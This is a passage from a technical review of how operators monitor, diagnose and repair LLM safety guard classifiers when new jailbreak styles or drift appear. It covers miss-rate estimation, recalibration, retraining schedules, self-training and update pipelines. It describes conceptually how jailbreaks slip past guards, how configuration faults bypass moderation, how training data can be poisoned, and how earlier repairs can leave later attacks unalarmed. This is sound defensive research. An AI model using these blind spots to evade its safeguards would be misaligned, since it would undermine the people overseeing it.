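4. Estimate the miss rate and the false positive rate there.
5. Choose between no action, a new cut-off, a temporary rule and retraining.

### Finding the cause

A fault in the surrounding software can let harmful requests through even when the guard works perfectly. Cunningham and colleagues found bugs during development that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave a product without triggering moderation. A monitor on the guard's scores can't detect requests that never reach the guard, so the operator should also check that the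 number of requests scored matches the number answered.

The operator can keep 1,000 old requests with their original scores and run them through the guard again after each alarm to tell whether the system or the traffic has changed. If the scores differ, something in the system has changed. Sahoo and colleagues advise retraining an embedding-based classifier after every update to the model underneath it. That may be unnecessary, because the ranking of requests barely moved in Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons, so setting a new cut-off on fresh benign traffic would have fixed most of the damage.

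| Cause | Scores on the old requests | What moves in the traffic | What the labels show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging fault | Same | All streams at once, often with missing or identical scores | Normal error rates |
| Model update | Different | All streams at once | More misses, more false positives or neither |
| Holiday or product launch | Same | A few topics, languages or customers | Normal error rates |
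| More of a familiar attack | Same | Blocked requests increase | More harmful requests, same miss rate |
| New jailbreak style | Same | A group of similar requests, mostly passed | Higher miss rate |
| New harmless style | Same | Blocked requests increase | Higher false positive rate |
| New usage policy | Same | Possibly nothing | Errors under the new rules only |

Monitoring passed and blocked requests separately narrows the search for an alarm's cause before anyone labels any requests. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, new categories of harm set off the monitor on passed traffic. The study also tested two artificial campaigns of harmless requests that the guard wrongly blocked, and in all 20 of those runs, the first alarm came from the blocked traffic.

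Labelling finds misses much faster once the operator knows where to look. Suppose the alarm comes from the example service's chemistry stream, where the new jailbreak style adds 800 requests to a daily total of 20,000 and the guard passes 640 of them. About 3.3% of the passed chemistry requests are now harmful, so a random sample of 200 should contain six or seven misses, compared with an average of 0.05 at the service's normal rate. Reading all 200 takes a little over three hours.

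The miss rate also depends on how many harmful requests the guard blocked. With $N_p$ passed and $N_b$ blocked requests, and harmful shares $\hat{p}_p$ and $\hat{p}_b$ in the two samples,

$$\hat{m} = \frac{N_p\,\hat{p}_p}{N_p\,\hat{p}_p + N_b\,\hat{p}_b}.$$

If reviewers find 7 harmful requests in a sample of 200 from the 19,573 passed, and 55 in a sample of 100 from the 427 blocked, the estimated miss rate is 74%. The uncertainty in the first sample alone gives a range of 54% to 86%. The estimate is imprecise, but even at the low end the guard misses more than half of the harmful requests in this stream. Labelling another 200 passed chemistry requests, from the reference window, would show whether the weakness is new or the guard was already this bad at chemistry.

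### Choosing a repair

If the error rates are normal, the guard needs no change. Otherwise, lowering the cut-off is the fastest repair, but it catches only jailbreaks that score just below the old cut-off, not those that score as low as ordinary requests. Suppose a lower cut-off raises the false positive rate from 1% to 2% and catches 30% of the new jailbreaks that the guard was missing. Across the whole service, it would catch 240 more attacks a day and wrongly block 9,950 more acceptable requests, or about 41 for each attack caught. Applied only to the chemistry stream, it would catch 192 more attacks a day and wrongly block 191 more acceptable requests.

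A temporary rule can catch harmful requests that the classifier misses. It might block requests that closely resemble confirmed examples, or send them to a stronger model. Ming and colleagues note that accumulated rules don't match an attack in a new form and that stored examples generalise weakly to variants, so a rule like this is a stopgap until a better repair is ready. Before using the rule, the operator should run it on traffic from a quiet period to count how many acceptable requests it would block.

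*Regime-Conditional Verification* describes a repair that falls between adding a rule and full retraining. The system uses the same probes to monitor for drift and to reverse verdicts that are more likely wrong than right. After an alarm, it refits the probes on 300 labels from an audit and tests them on another 300. It accepts the new probes if, compared with before the drift, the catch rate has fallen by no more than 5 points and the false positive rate has risen by no more than 5. After four failed attempts, it calls for retraining the guard.

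Refitting the probes worked in 79 of 100 simulated drift episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt, with a median of 600 labels. But the refitted probes caught more than the old ones in only 44 of those 79, and the median change was 1.4 points, well within the measurement error of 3–7 points, so in many episodes the old probes would probably have done about as well. Another 13 episodes failed even with every available label. In the one where the team then retrained the guard itself, the guard's own catch rate rose by 6.3 points, and the new guard with refitted probes met the standard in all five runs on a large test set.

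The label counts also depend on which requests are sampled for labeling. At the typical alarm, about 11.5% of the traffic belonged to the new category, so 300 labels included about 35 examples of it. A random sample of 300 requests that the example service passed would include, on average, 0.24 new jailbreaks, while 300 requests from the chemistry stream would include about 10.

Repairs can make the next attack harder to detect. After each successful repair, the system added the new category to its reference traffic. Two of the five tests with several attacks in a row ended when an attack raised no alarm, because the reference already contained so much earlier attack material. Without an alarm there was no audit, so there were no labels to show whether the guard was missing anything.

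### Automatic recalibration

Weighted conformal prediction tries to adjust the guard after an alarm without new labels. The ordinary version works as follows:

1. Take $n$ labelled requests from before the change. For each, compute $\alpha_i$, which is 1 minus the probability the guard gave to the correct label.
2. Find the threshold $\hat{q}$ that about 90% of these values don't exceed.
3. For a new request, keep every label whose $\alpha$ is at most $\hat{q}$. If exactly one label remains, use it. Otherwise, send the request to a reviewer.

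If old and new requests are exchangeable, the correct label is among those kept at least 90% of the time. This share is the *coverage*. The weighted version allows for a change in the mix of requests by giving each old request the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

when it computes the threshold. If role-play grows from 10% to 30% of traffic, for example, each old role-play request counts three times.

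Nobody knows these probabilities, so Leong estimated the weights by training a classifier to separate old embeddings from new ones, and limited them to between 0.1 and 10. The classifier separated the two groups perfectly for three guards (Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Text-Moderation), so all 300 weights were set to the lower limit of 0.1. On the paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage had fallen from 89% to 17.5%, and weighting raised it to 19%.

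Even that small gain may come from the formula. Leong's version gives the new request a weight of 1, so the total weight is $300 \times 0.1 + 1 = 31$. Reaching 90% of that total takes 279 of the 300 old requests. This moves the threshold from the 90.3% point to the 93% point, whatever the new traffic looks like.

The failure was silent because the program still returned a valid threshold. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is a standard check on the weights, was 300, the best possible value. An operator should therefore also check what share of the weights is at a limit.

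With the embeddings reduced to 32 dimensions, coverage on the published jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The repair is fragile, since ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions and both guards' weights collapsed at 128. Leong measured the recovery only on this kind of change.

Coverage can rise without the guard becoming more accurate. A threshold that kept both labels for every request would have 100% coverage but send all the traffic to reviewers. Leong did not measure how often requests would go to review. At 5%, the example service's reviewers would have 50,000 requests to read each day. Reweighting also could not correct the shift in this test, because the old requests were all harmless and the new ones all harmful. An operator facing a new jailbreak would do better to label some examples of it.

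### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Operators can also retrain at fixed intervals, whether or not an alarm has gone off. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simple classifier that stayed frozen between updates. Each artificial stream had 10,000 records, with drift starting halfway through. The classifier was allowed 5, 10 or 20 updates per stream. The table shows average accuracy after the drift began.

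| When the classifier was retrained | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At regular intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors passed a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN raised an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule did better on sudden and gradual drift, and its worse result on recurring drift could be due to chance. False alarms explain much of the result. When updates took effect quickly, the error limit triggered so many false alarms that it used up every update before a sudden drift arrived. ADWIN had the opposite problem on gradual drift, where it used only 30% of its updates. An operator who checks each alarm before retraining would avoid wasting updates on false alarms, but would still retrain too rarely if the detector raised too few alarms.

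Updates can also fall behind schedule if each one takes longer than the interval between them. When updates were scheduled every 500 records but 520 arrived during training and release, the system skipped every second update. A guard that takes ten days to retrain and release can't follow a weekly schedule either.

Other studies report better results with alarms. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that retraining after drift alarms gave about the same accuracy as retraining at every interval. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which covers forecasts of computer capacity, reports that retraining after alarms required fewer updates than a monthly schedule. It reduced retraining by 50–67% on four of the machines, though the forecasts were slightly worse on three of those. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes a learned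 rule that beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, even when labels arrived late. None of these systems was a guard model, and Dasari's classifiers had a correct label for every record.

The best interval depends on the costs of retraining and of mistakes, as well as on the model's future performance, as *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) explains. In a simple case, the number of extra misses per day grows by $g$ each day after an update, and an update costs as much as $C$ misses. Retraining every $T$ days then has a daily cost of

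$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{g}}.$$

At the rate of decline that Piet and colleagues measured over nine months, $g$ would be about 1 for the example service. Monthly retraining is then best if the operator would accept up to 450 missed harmful requests to avoid one update, and weekly retraining is best if the operator would accept up to 25.

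### Learning from the guard's own verdicts

Scheduled retraining needs labels, and Piet and colleagues tested whether the detector could generate these labels itself. Each week, the latest version of the detector labelled the new requests, and the team trained the next version on everything collected so far. For comparison, they also retrained with the true label of every request, which would be far too expensive to obtain in practice. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught.

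| Human labels at the start | False positive rate | Frozen | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One month | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

With a month of human labels, retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on true ones. The jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise nearly all of this week's. With only a week of human labels, weekly self-training caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at the 1% false positive rate, about half a point less than no retraining. Self-training monthly instead caught 96.7%. The team ran these versions only once, so the half-point loss could be chance, but the larger gap between 97.5% and the 99.8% from true labels is less likely to be.

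Self-training fails when the guard misses most of a new style, because every request it misses enters the training data labelled "acceptable". In the example service, a week of the new jailbreak style would add 5,600 wrong labels and 1,400 right ones. Retraining on them could teach the guard to pass the attacks it still blocks. Even more of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts would be mislabelled, about nine in ten. Active Monitoring, which tests whether a suspected jailbreak works on other questions, could correct some of these labels. It recognised 75% of the jailbreaks that the detector had missed and that had produced a harmful reply.

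Retraining only on difficult examples uses less data but gives worse results. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector on only the half of the data it was least confident about, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, no better than the frozen model. On gambling requests, Ming and colleagues' guard had an F1 score of 90.1 after training on only the new examples that were hard for the old guard, compared with 98.6 when some easy ones were added. Xin and colleagues also got better results from a mixture that included hard examples than from a random balanced sample.

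Outsiders can plant training examples too. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies attacks on a system that expands a few reported jailbreaks into a larger training set. Some aim to make the retrained guard block acceptable requests, and others aim to make it miss harmful ones. People should confirm examples before they enter the training data, and the operator should test each new version on requests from outside the update process.

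### Sangfor's one-day update

Sangfor's production system automates most of the work but leaves confirming the threat to people, which takes two hours. Language models then write new training examples in five hours. Checking and balancing the examples takes three hours and training takes six, for a total of 16. Two of the six published updates needed an extra eight-hour training stage. Staff took 40–90 hours per threat when they did the work by hand.

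The system releases a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. After two failures, it hands the threat to staff. Every version starts from the original base model and trains on all the data kept so far, so a bad update can't damage later ones. Over the six updates, scores on six general safety benchmarks changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points, which is good evidence that the updates did not undo the guard's earlier training.

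From April to June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples. Before the change, staff could handle at most three or four threats a month. But Sangfor's figures measure repair time from when staff begin to confirm a threat, so a jailbreak that went unnoticed for three weeks would still count as a 16-hour update.

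Ming and colleagues kept the human check because it makes the training data harder to poison. Yang and colleagues' AdaptiveGuard instead updates a small part of its weights automatically whenever its detector flags a request as unfamiliar. It reached its best performance against new attacks after a median of two updates and kept an F1 score of 85% on familiar requests. But it can't learn threats that its detector doesn't flag, such as the false territorial claims and dangerous advice in Sangfor's comparison.

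### What AI laboratories have disclosed

The large AI companies have published less detail than Sangfor, but they describe a similar mix of monitoring and outside reports. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it can often fix a weakness in 1–10 days by adjusting the classifiers, but fixing a fundamental flaw exposed by an attack may take weeks or months. Its response depends partly on how widely known the jailbreak is and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users.

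Anthropic also runs larger classifiers offline, where they don't have to answer instantly, to look for jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed. This is the same idea as auditing passed requests with a stronger model. Anthropic also pays outside companies to watch forums and black markets, and it offered $1,500–$26,000 for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company expects people to find new ones.

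OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute from May to August 2025, meeting about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI addressed some of the problems by changing the product's software, others by changing how it enforced its policies, and the rest by retraining classifiers. In July 2026, it turned a temporary bounty for universal biology jailbreaks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

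These accounts are mostly about jailbreaks that somebody found and reported. Anthropic says 1–10 days is often possible, but this is not a measured average. Neither that range nor Sangfor's 16 hours includes the time before anyone noticed the problem.

### Misses from the first attack to the repair

The harm from a new attack depends on both detection delay and repair time. In the example service, the new jailbreak style causes 750 extra misses a day until a repair takes effect. The table compares three ways of handling it, assuming repair takes either one day, as at Sangfor, or ten days, the upper end of Anthropic's range. The last column applies the same three approaches to the slow nine-month decline.

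| Method | Wait before repair begins | Extra misses, one-day repair | Extra misses, ten-day repair | Extra misses, slow decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly audit | 10 days | 8,250 | 15,000 | About 36,000 |
| Novelty alarm | 1 day | 1,500 | 8,250 | Unclear |
| Monthly retraining | 15 days on average | 12,000 | 18,750 | About 4,000 |

The audit is the random one described earlier, which raises an alarm at six misses a week. The novelty alarm needs a cluster of 30, which takes one to four hours to fill if 20–60% of the new style scores above the novelty cut-off. The table includes a full day for staff to review the cluster. If the novelty detector scores the new style as familiar, no cluster forms and the audit's figures apply instead.

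Monthly retraining is the slowest response to the sudden attack, and its figures are optimistic. They are valid only if the training data contain enough correctly labelled examples, but the audit would find only about 12 of the missed attacks in 15 days. In the slow decline, however, monthly retraining results in about a ninth as many extra misses as the audit, which would hardly ever raise an alarm. The novelty alarm's result in the slow decline depends on whether the missed requests resemble each other.

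A temporary rule is most useful when retraining is slow. Suppose the novelty alarm goes off after a day, retraining takes ten more, and a rule that stops 70% of the extra misses is ready one day after the alarm. The rule reduces the total number of extra misses from 8,250 to about 3,500. If retraining took only one day, the rule would prevent no misses, because the retrained guard would be ready at the same time.
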